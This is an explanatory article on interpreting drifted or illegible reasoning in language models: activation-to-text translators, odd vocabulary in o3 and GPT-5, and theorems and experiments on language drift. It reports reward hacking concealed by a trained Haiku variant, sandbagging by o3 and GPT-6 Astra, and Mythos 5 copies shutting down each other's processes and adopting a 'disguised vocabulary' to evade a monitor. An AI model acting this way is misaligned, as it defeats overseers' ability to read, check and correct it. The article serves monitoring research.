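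The paraphraser isn't given the question, but it can still guess the reasoning from a few words. "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany" are enough for a language model to write a coherent chain of reasoning, whether or not the original was coherent. A grader that scores overall similarity might also miss one altered step. The questions the model answered wrongly would make a better test, since a faithful translation has to preserve the errors.

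The experiment shows that a model trained to write in a code can still have readable hidden states. But ROT-13 is an easy case, because every encoded word has an exact English equivalent. The model also learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning, which Fang and Marks point out may have preserved much of the original model's internal representations. The simplest solution may have been to keep reasoning in English and apply the cipher near the end. Multilingual models often pass through their dominant language in a similar way.

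A private vocabulary that develops during reinforcement learning may have no such equivalent. If a model gives "watchers" a meaning of its own, projection might just return "watchers". The meaning might take a whole sentence to express, or have no clear English counterpart, and researchers would have no known correct translation to check theirs against. Latent thoughts also differ from the hidden states in this experiment, because they replace written tokens, while those hidden states came from a model that was writing a full text.

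### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way to train a translator without question-and-answer pairs or a key. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone.

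For an activation h, a description z and a reconstructor R, the error is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors:

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from those descriptions. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

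FVE = 1 − L / L(mean)

Here L is averaged over many activations, and L(mean) is the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries that another Claude model had written about what a language model might be attending to in a passage. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. When they skipped it, some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. In runs that included it, paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the two parts weren't relying on a code hidden in the wording. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries may still have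 biased the descriptions towards the other model's idea of what reasoning looks like.

Reconstruction helps control for guessing, because a generic description would fit many activations and wouldn't let the reconstructor tell them apart. But an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 still leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. In CODI's latent thoughts, a small share of the directions carried most of the measured influence on arithmetic. If the same is true of larger models, the reconstructor could rebuild most of a vector from a description that leaves out what determines the answer.

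Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on hidden states from ordinary text. The same approach could in principle work for latent thoughts, because training requires activations but not correct descriptions of them. iter.ca planned a similar method that would use reinforcement learning to find ordinary text ending in the same hidden state as a given latent thought, but the notes report no result.

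### Invented details and tests of use

NLA descriptions often contain false details. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In a larger sample, claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

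The researchers looked for ways to identify the false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak check on any single claim. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Both results concern claims about the input text, which a person can verify. It is unknown whether the same signs distinguish true from false claims about a model's reasoning.

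Editing a description tests whether its content affects what the model does. At the end of the carrot line, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, to the model's hidden state at that position:

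h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. A more direct test replaced the hidden state with the reconstructed one. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently changed the rhyme in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

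An edit containing the word "mouse" might make that word more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something about the reward, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

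Descriptions can also lead to predictions that other evidence confirms. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples in the training data.

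In another case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this.

### Use in safety testing and monitoring

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic, and that it rose or fell as expected when they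 steered the model's internal representation of being tested.

Each percentage is the share of transcripts in which at least one description, from 50 sampled positions, mentioned a test. A different sampling rule would give different figures, and the percentages don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested. The method can also miss a model's suspicion. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it. The absence of such descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

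NLAs also helped audit a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with NLAs discovered this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. NLAs trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

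Some of a model's internal content may be impossible to put into words. According to the abstract listed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, while a much larger volume of processing happens automatically. An NLA starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may have some of the same limits.

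When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, they also required too much computation to be practical for covering every token of a long transcript or monitoring a model throughout training, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. By December, however, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The interpretability team wants such monitors because more of a model's reasoning may now happen outside its written text, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

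## What is seen in the reasoning text of deployed models

When a model reasons in words, anyone with the transcript can start reading it without a probe or a translator, and developers can search hundreds of thousands of transcripts for odd wording. Outsiders usually see only summaries of a commercial model's reasoning, which can leave out the odd wording. Most public evidence about the leading models therefore comes from passages that developers and their testing partners chose to publish. Readers can see from these passages what drifted text looks like, but can't tell how common it is.

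### From mixed languages to strange English

One early case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The company reported that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the follow-up model, R1, it added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Text that mixes languages is fairly easy to decode, because a reader who knows the languages can understand it as long as each word keeps its usual meaning.

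OpenAI and Apollo Research's 2025 study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals, found more odd English in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Besides "watchers" and "overshadow", the model repeatedly used "disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage". One line reads "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible". How often the words appeared varied between test environments.

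The GPT-5 fragments from METR's evaluation share some of this vocabulary, including "overshadow" and "illusions". They also repeatedly have stray quotation marks where a word should be. In one step, GPT-5 plans to save "the improved" something after training. The missing word could reasonably be "model", since the passage is about code that trains one, but the same marks also follow "maintain optimizer", where "model" doesn't fit. If the marks replace many different words, they have no fixed meaning, and a reader has to work out each missing word from the rest of the sentence.

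The study of o3 did not find this vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. This makes the vocabulary harder to decode, because outside researchers can't use vocabulary projection, patching or trained translators on o3 or GPT-5, whose weights are private.

### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's models had seemed largely free of this problem until June, when the company published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used older Claude models to summarise a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training and flag anything surprising. In a few reinforcement learning environments, Mythos 5 had started using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long attempts. It typically switched back to a more normal style shortly before calling a tool or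 replying to a person.

The most extreme text came from attempts at a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts started out understandable and gradually became incomprehensible. The published passage joins nearly all its words with hyphens and is full of arrows, card symbols and skulls. It also contains a German curse and a long scream in capital letters.

Anthropic also ran an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions. In each one, a model probed Mythos 5 in a simulated scenario, and another model scored the transcript on several dozen qualities. One of these was "illegible thinking", meaning reasoning text that is unlike a human's and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this quality than three earlier Claude models. The scorer was a Claude model, so its scores may differ from a human reader's.

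Most of the drift was milder than in the card puzzle. Anthropic describes the reasoning as dense, full of jargon or telegraphic, and in rare cases almost completely illegible. In one audit session, Mythos 5 used a Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence while investigating whether someone had tampered with its experiment files. In context, the sentence clearly means that a backup file proves that the original count was 7.

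Mythos 5's reasoning was harder to read, but the model was no more deceptive on the measures Anthropic reports. Its reasoning misrepresented its replies about as often as the reasoning of two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, did. The model was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

Anthropic's monitoring found only one case in which models tried to disguise their reasoning. Several copies of Mythos 5 that were solving mathematics problems had accidentally been started in the same working directory, and they began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This incident differs from drift because the models chose to change their wording to avoid detection, while the card-puzzle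 jargon appeared during training with no sign of such a purpose.

### Later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that illegible thinking was slightly more common in these models than in Claude Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Drift therefore doesn't simply increase with each new model.

Readable reasoning can still be hard to monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 controlled the contents of its reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models. It also found that in some tests Mythos 5.1 was better than the others at completing a covert side task unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, though its text is clearer than Mythos 5's.

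OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, similarly reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra uses steganography, which means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary and unrelated. This is reassuring about hidden messages, but it doesn't show whether Astra's wording has drifted as o3's did, because o3's vocabulary never looked ordinary.

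### Shorthand that an expert can expand

The right way to decode drifted text depends on why it is hard to read. Some of it is dense shorthand whose words and symbols have stable meanings, so a reader with the right background can expand it. Much of the card-puzzle passage appears to be shorthand, although Anthropic presents it as an extreme example of illegibility.

The notation fits FreeCell, a solitaire game in which a player moves cards between columns and can park a few of them in holding cells. Four pieces of the passage, in order, can be read like this:

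| Text | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| {6♠}+2 | The 6 of spades is in a cell and two cells are free |
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | The 9 of hearts joins it and one cell is free |
| {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | The 4 of clubs takes the last cell |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The 8 of hearts needs a cell, but none is free |

On this reading, the game has three cells. This can be checked against another part of the passage, which gives the "cap" on a "chunk" of cards as 4 in one place and 1 in another. In FreeCell, a player with no empty column can move one more card at a time than there are empty cells, so the cap would be four with all three cells empty and one with all three full. The reading therefore explains two numbers that were not used to produce it, which is better evidence than a plausible paraphrase.

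With this key, the skulls mark plans that fail because too many cards need a cell at once, and the scream follows another failure. Some parts, such as "crack" and a run of repeated Fs, remain unclear, and checking whether the moves are legal would require the layout of the cards. A monitor that knows the game could still follow much of the argument, even though the text contains almost no English sentences.

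A milder version of this style has reached ordinary users. People call it "Claudish", after the English that Claude Code and other coding agents write. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng gives "gated on", "load-bearing" and "byte-identical" as examples. These terms already exist in technical fields, but agents use them so often, and pack complicated relationships into such short statements, that the text is hard to read.

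An invented example is "The release is gated on the schema check, which is load-bearing." In plain English, the release can't go ahead until the data format check passes, and other parts of the system depend on that check. Deng built a translator for such text and a dictionary of common expressions. He also noticed that he and others in the technology industry had started using these expressions.

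Claudish appears in text written for users, so it doesn't show how the agents reason. Its shorthand is comparatively easy to decode because the terms have public definitions, specialists can check a translation, and a user can ask the agent to explain itself. The main difficulty is that Claude, as Deng points out, can draw on the vocabularies of more technical communities than any one person is likely to know.

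Developers can also reduce the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models' communication clearer than that of earlier Fable and Mythos models. This doesn't show that their reasoning is also clearer, since Mythos 5 often switched to a more normal style just before it replied.

### Words with private meanings

When a model uses a familiar word in a sense of its own, readers usually work out the meaning from sentences where everything else is clear. Readers of o3's transcripts concluded in this way that "watchers" refers to human overseers. Knowledge of a technical field doesn't help with such words.

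The table sets sentences where context suggests a meaning for three of o3's words beside others where that meaning doesn't help much.

| Word | Apparent meaning | Where context suggests it | Where it doesn't settle the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| watchers | Human overseers | Other suspicious transcripts | "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers" |
| disclaim | State or warn | "They disclaim", followed by a warning about deployment | "we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage" |
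| overshadow | Override | Developer instructions "overshadow" those of users | "They may test overshadow" |

The first phrase in the last column comes from a short passage that shows how much meaning a reader can recover from context. It begins "The summary says improved 7.7 but we can glean", followed by a string that includes "disclaim disclaim synergy". "Let's craft" appears later, and "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers" appears near the end.

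A reader can tell that a summary gives a figure of 7.7, that the model has inferred something further, and that it is about to write a response. With the gloss for "watchers", the ending seems to concern what the overseers will see, but not what the model intends to do about them. The model may plan to tell the overseers something, if "disclaim" means "state", or to deny something to them, if the word keeps its dictionary meaning. These readings have opposite implications for safety, and the passage doesn't contain enough information to choose between them.

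A gloss like this is still useful because a reader who knows it can flag the passage for a closer look, although they can learn it only by reading other transcripts. The evidence isn't strong enough for a monitor to treat the flag as a translation.

In other places the odd word hardly affects the meaning. During a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), o3 wrote that it could "elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent", then proposed getting five answers, or 50%, right. A reader can understand the plan without knowing what "overshadow" means, and the sentence reads more smoothly if the word is left out.

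Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the o3 study, has argued that such words often have meanings. For example, he says a person can often more or less understand the phrase "disclaim illusions of" followed by a topic. But he thinks the words' meanings change with context, they are not always used coherently, and none of their meanings exactly matches standard English, though some come close.

If Schoen is right, a simple word list will fail even when each entry correctly describes some uses. A decoder would need to assign a meaning to each occurrence and test it on sentences not used to choose it. It would also need to be able to leave a word undefined. Otherwise it could always find a meaning that makes the sentence coherent, much as a translator of activations can invent a plausible description.

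Asking the model what its odd words mean has not helped so far. In one brief, informal attempt, someone gave o3 five of these words and asked what special meanings they might have, but got nothing useful. Even a confident answer would have needed checking, since a model can use a word consistently without being able to define it.

### Repetition that may mean nothing

Some of the strange words may be filler. In the sandbagging transcripts from the o3 study, the word "marinade" occurs 114 times, 100 of them in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A phrase that barely changes from one problem to another can't carry much information about any particular problem. It might still mark a stage in the reasoning, as a person says "right, then" before starting a new task, or it might do nothing.

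Grammar gives another clue to whether these words carry meaning or are filler. In the passages that readers discussed, "overshadow" and "disclaim" sometimes took endings that suited the sentence, while "marinade" and "illusions" never changed form. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "overshadows" can be made up of entirely different tokens from "overshadow". A model could therefore use "overshadows" normally and still use "overshadow" as filler.

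One user informally tested how o3 treats these words when they appear in a prompt. The user asked for a new kind of sudoku and scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and "overshadow" through the request. The reasoning shown to the user never mentioned them. When the user wrote "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer" instead, o3 remarked on the strange words. The difference suggested that o3 ignores its own odd vocabulary.

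The result did not replicate well. When another person repeated the "glitch" request, o3 mentioned only aiming for a "glitchy feel". A third version of the request, which used related words such as "renounce" and "sauce", produced one brief comment about renouncing "references", a word that was not in the request. Each test was apparently a single run, and the testers saw only summaries of the reasoning. The experiment also concerns words in a user's request, which a model could ignore while still relying on the same words in its own reasoning.

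Real filler has no meaning to decode, so the task is to recognise it. The best test would be to remove the repeated words from the reasoning and let the model continue. If its answers stay the same across many problems, the words' content probably doesn't matter. A drop in accuracy wouldn't by itself show that the words had meaning, because even meaningless tokens can give a model extra positions at which to compute, as in the pause-as-thought model.

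### How often reasoning becomes illegible

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four, which Jose classes as non-reasoning models, were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. Each model gave at least 198 responses.

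Jose divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each one graded, with higher scores for less legible text. The table shows how R1's text on one chemistry question varied with the score. The question was how many products can form when a base reacts with bromobenzene containing one atom of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen written as D.

| Score | Fragment | What a reader can recover |
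|---|---|---|
| 1 | "how many organic products are formed" | Everything |
| 3 | "recaptures D or H in different positions" | The argument, in condensed form |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" | The argument, if "benz Sibelius" is benzyne, a short-lived ring molecule |
| 7 | "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" | One claim about the structure of benzyne |
| 8 | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern" | Little apart from the final answer, which appears nearby |

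Jose considers text that scores above 5 difficult to monitor, but the score combines different kinds of drift. Compressed chemistry and a string of unrelated words can both make a chunk hard to read, though an expert could expand only the chemistry.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible reasoning, but each returned to legible text for its answer. R1 and QwQ wrote fairly legible chains of thought about half the time. DeepSeek built R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never produced illegible text, so reinforcement learning is a likely cause of the illegibility. Qwen3 is harder to compare because its training included two rounds of imitating clean reasoning, one after a stage of reinforcement learning.

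Model size had little effect on legibility. Chains of thought usually began very legibly and became less legible towards the end, as Mythos 5's reasoning on the card puzzle later did. Harder questions also produced less legible reasoning, even after Jose adjusted for the length of the text. The six Claude models seemed to prove that strong reasoning can stay readable, but the Mythos 5 findings weaken that as a general claim about Claude.

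### What happens without the illegible parts

If the illegible text contributed nothing, a model should do about as well without it. Jose tested this with QwQ by cutting each chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or higher. A fresh copy of the model received the part before the cut and had to answer immediately, because when allowed to continue reasoning it often wrote as much again or more. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%.

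Jose concluded that the illegible portions are useful to the model. Critics pointed out that the test removes everything after the cut, including any clear reasoning. Suppose a model is adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. It writes that 43 and 29 make 72, then reaches 158 and 170 in steps with nonsense words mixed in. A cut at the first nonsense word removes those later steps, so the model's answer would probably get worse even if every nonsense word was useless.

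Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks remove less of the clear text just before the illegible part, but the clear text after it is still lost, so the objection still applies. The interruption itself may also lower accuracy, since the model has to answer from reasoning that stops abruptly. A useful control would be to cut fully legible chains of thought at the same points and force an immediate answer. If accuracy fell by as much, lost reasoning time would explain the result.

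The test therefore shows that something after the cut often matters, but not that the strange words do. To test the strange words alone, one critic suggested having a capable language model delete only the nonsensical ones. Because the edited text might itself lower the accuracy of a model used to its own style, the critic proposed training the model on such text before measuring its accuracy. The critic gave a 90% chance that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for text as strange as o3's.

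Their disagreement is partly about whether anyone can tell which words are useless. In one illegible passage, a string of unrelated words ends with "leading possibly to three product calculation", and three was the answer. Jose asked an older Claude model to explain the passage, but it replied only that it was confused. An editor that can't recognise the useful words might delete them along with the filler, and the resulting drop in accuracy would be stronger evidence of the editor's mistake than of the filler being useful.

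Jose also looked for signs that illegible reasoning works better than plain language. He collected 100 responses from QwQ to each question and compared each one's legibility with whether its answer was correct. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged only 0.061. This makes it unlikely that QwQ had developed a more effective private language. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, because a model may write longer and stranger text when it is already struggling, and those attempts would be less accurate anyway.

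## Proofs and training experiments on language drift

If someone works out what "watchers" means in o3's reasoning, the same interpretation will work for other models only if they drift in similar ways, which depends on why they drift. Sullivan and Koller study the causes of drift and whether models drift alike, using a formal definition of drift, three theorems, and a comparison of 30 small models.

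### Drift as a number

The definition treats human language as a probability distribution. For a question x, P(z, y | x) is the probability that a person would write the reasoning text z and the answer y, and π(z, y | x) is the probability that the model would. Drift is then

LD(π) = the average over questions x of: the sum over all z and y of P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure used earlier in causal tracing. Here it grows as the model assigns too little probability to text that people write.

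Suppose the solution to the earlier dog-grooming problem could be worded in only two ways, with "the cost of the grooming" or "the cost of the dog", and people chose the grooming version 90% of the time. A model that used each wording half the time would have a drift of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

| Model writes "cost of the grooming" | Model writes "cost of the dog" | Drift |
|---|---|---|
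| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.82 |
| 0% | 100% | Infinite |

Nobody can calculate this number for a real model, because nobody knows P. The definition is a tool for proofs, and it doesn't always match what a reader would call drift. A model that always wrote the readable phrase "the cost of the grooming" would also have infinite drift, because people sometimes write the other phrase and the model never would. A model that wrote like a person half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

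### What the three theorems establish

For the proofs, Sullivan and Koller simplify a run of RLVR, which rewards only correct final answers, to any sequence of models whose average reward never falls. They simplify a run of supervised fine-tuning to any sequence of models whose fit to the training examples never gets worse.

The first theorem is that drift during RLVR has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning text people are least likely to write, followed by the most probable correct answer, and mixes it with the starting model. If the starting model is right 40% of the time and the hypothetical model is always right, a mixture with 90% of the hypothetical model is right 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 100% = 94% of the time. As the hypothetical model's share increases, the reward keeps rising while the probability of ordinary reasoning text falls towards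 zero, so drift grows without limit.

The proof shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but not that training produces it, because it leaves out the training algorithm. In practice, reinforcement learning makes rewarded texts more likely, but the model must first produce them, so a text it virtually never writes has little chance of receiving a reward. Sullivan and Koller themselves say that RLVR does not in itself cause drift, and they cite a finding that reinforcement learning tends to favour solutions close to the starting model.

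The second theorem is that drift during supervised fine-tuning has a finite upper limit. The gap between human language and the training examples is fixed, and training cannot widen the average gap between the examples and the model beyond its starting size. These two gaps together limit how far the model can move from human language.

A finite limit can still be very large, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift more than an RLVR run on the same task. The training examples may also be unreadable. Fang and Marks, for instance, used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason in a cipher.

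The third theorem has the most worrying interpretation, which is that whatever limit a developer sets on drift, some model beyond that limit earns more reward than any model within it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot limit drift without limiting performance, and suggest that making reasoning easier to monitor may also limit performance.

In the proof, the highest-scoring model always gives the answer most likely to be correct. It never gives the other answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite by definition. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within the drift limit raises the reward. No model within the limit can score higher than the best one, so the mixture must exceed the limit.

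This argument holds even if the reasoning text doesn't change. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but gives the correct answer more often. At 99% accuracy its drift is 0.14, and at 99.99% it is 0.60. Drift becomes infinite only at 100%, and the reasoning text is equally readable at every accuracy level.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts as drift. Their example is a task that most people fail because human reasoning about it mostly leads to wrong answers. A model that kept the same reasoning but gave right answers would be writing faulty arguments followed by correct conclusions, so its text would no longer mean what it appears to mean.

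However, the model could instead write the rare correct argument every time. Suppose one person in a thousand solves the problem, in plain English. If we lump all other texts together, a model that writes that solution 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 6.9. Yet anyone who can follow the solution can read the model's reasoning. The definition counts this improvement as drift, so the theorem does not show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally, and they note that the proof doesn't show how much drift a useful gain in reward requires.

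### Thirty training runs

Their experiment tests a narrower idea, that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Sometimes RLVR only makes a model use a skill it already has, which they call behaviour sharpening, and the model can keep its existing way of writing. But when the model has to discover a new way to reason, nothing in the reward keeps that reasoning in ordinary language.

The experiments used three base models (models with only general training on text): Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model had five RLVR runs and five supervised runs on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, each with a different random seed. Because the models were weak, this easy dataset acted as a hard, unfamiliar task, and it still provided written solutions for supervised training.

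The base models often answered a question and then invented more questions. Only the last answer earned a reward, so a model could fail just because it didn't stop. Qwen's first answer was right on 41% of the problems, and its last answer was right on a separate 20%. It could therefore already solve 61% of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems before RLVR and had to learn something new.

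To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each reasoning text at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models read each fragment without the question and guessed the answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

The table's legibility figures compare RLVR with supervised training across all cut-off points. A negative figure means the RLVR text was harder to follow. The matched comparison uses versions of the models with similar accuracy.

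| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first and last answers combined | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
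| Legibility to other runs, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

As the hypothesis predicts, RLVR made the text of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than supervised training did, while Qwen's was about equally legible either way. A problem about sheep in three cities shows how the measure can detect drift. Llama called 240 the total for all three cities when it had added up only two, then added the third city's 20 sheep. A reader who saw only the text up to 240 would probably guess the wrong answer.

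The gap has other possible explanations. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate GSM8K solutions, and the chat models used as readers may have seen similar solutions in their own training, which would make the supervised text easier for them to follow. Sullivan and Koller used base models to avoid such contamination in the models they trained, but the readers were chat models. Gemma also solved only 12% of the problems after RLVR, so some of its text may be confused rather than drifted.

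The evidence that novelty matters is also weak, because it comes from comparing one model with two others. Qwen differs from Llama and Gemma in its earlier training as well as in how well it could already do arithmetic. A more convincing test would be to train the same model on one task it can nearly do and another it can't, then compare the drift.

### Whether one dictionary could serve several models

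In the second legibility test, Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR were worse at interpreting one another's text than the supervised runs were. If RLVR had pushed every run towards the same dialect, this should have been easy. For example, if every Llama run used "the cost of the dog" for the price of grooming, they could all interpret the phrase. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, and that even a model trained on the same data may be unable to monitor another reliably.

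This is a reasonable interpretation, but the comparison favours the supervised runs because they all imitated the same written solutions, a common standard that the RLVR runs lacked. In all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, the disadvantage of RLVR text was also smaller when other runs read it than when chat models did. Runs of the same model may share some of their drift, although the two groups of readers differ in too many ways for this to be firm evidence. A better test would compare how well another run of the same model and an unrelated model of equal skill follow the same text.

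Larger models share some odd words, such as "overshadow" in o3 and GPT-5. A shared base model or training on o3's reasoning text could explain this, but the public evidence doesn't show which. In either case, a dictionary of these words built for one model would be more likely to work for a related model than for an independent one.

Even a dictionary of one model's terms can go out of date during training. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study, with Apollo Research, of o3 at successive points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common, and they increasingly referred to people or systems outside the scenario that might be checking or grading the model. For example, "scoreboard" might refer to part of the task early in training and to whatever determines the reward later. These words look normal in a sentence,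 so the researchers needed extensive manual review to find them.

Names can change meaning too. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took this for a mistake. OpenAI later found that the model uses "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five test scenarios, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". Someone who read it literally would therefore conclude that the model was wrong about who was testing it, when it may only have meant that this was a safety test.

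### Rival explanations

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) describes six possible causes of odd reasoning text and suggests evidence that could distinguish them. Several could operate at once. Safety training, in the last row of the table, is another possible cause that emerged later.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for | Consequence for translation |
|---|---|---|
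| A more efficient language | Accuracy drops a lot without the odd words | The words have meanings, perhaps with no short English equivalent |
| Leftover habits | Accuracy barely changes without them | There is nothing to translate |
| A way to break out of repetitive thinking | Odd words come in large blocks, and removing them does some harm | A reader can note the fresh start but will find no content |
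| Deliberate hiding | Odd words are more common when people may be checking | The apparent meaning may be a disguise |
| No pressure towards ordinary language | Penalising odd wording costs no accuracy | Ordinary words should be able to replace the odd ones |
| Conflicting habits | Odd text appears on unusual combinations of topics | The text may reflect a breakdown rather than a thought |
| Safety training | Odd text increases after safety training | Text from before that stage may be easier to read |

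Efficiency might explain the drift, because developers often penalise long reasoning, which encourages a model to pack more into fewer tokens. DeepSeek V3.2's training included a length penalty, and its text does become terser as it works through a puzzle, dropping verbs and spaces and shortening the names of animals. But the abbreviations hardly save any tokens. "Dg" uses two tokens, one more than "Dog", and one passage of this shorthand took 92 tokens but would have taken 89 with full names.

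Imitation explains this better than compression. People shorten words in their notes to save keystrokes, and the model seems to have learned their style. Some models' reasoning also contains a Chinese typing error that people make when they type phonetically, replacing one character with another that has the same pronunciation. If the shorthand comes from human notes, a reader who knows the subject should be able to expand it. Imitation doesn't explain strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", which don't resemble anyone's notes.

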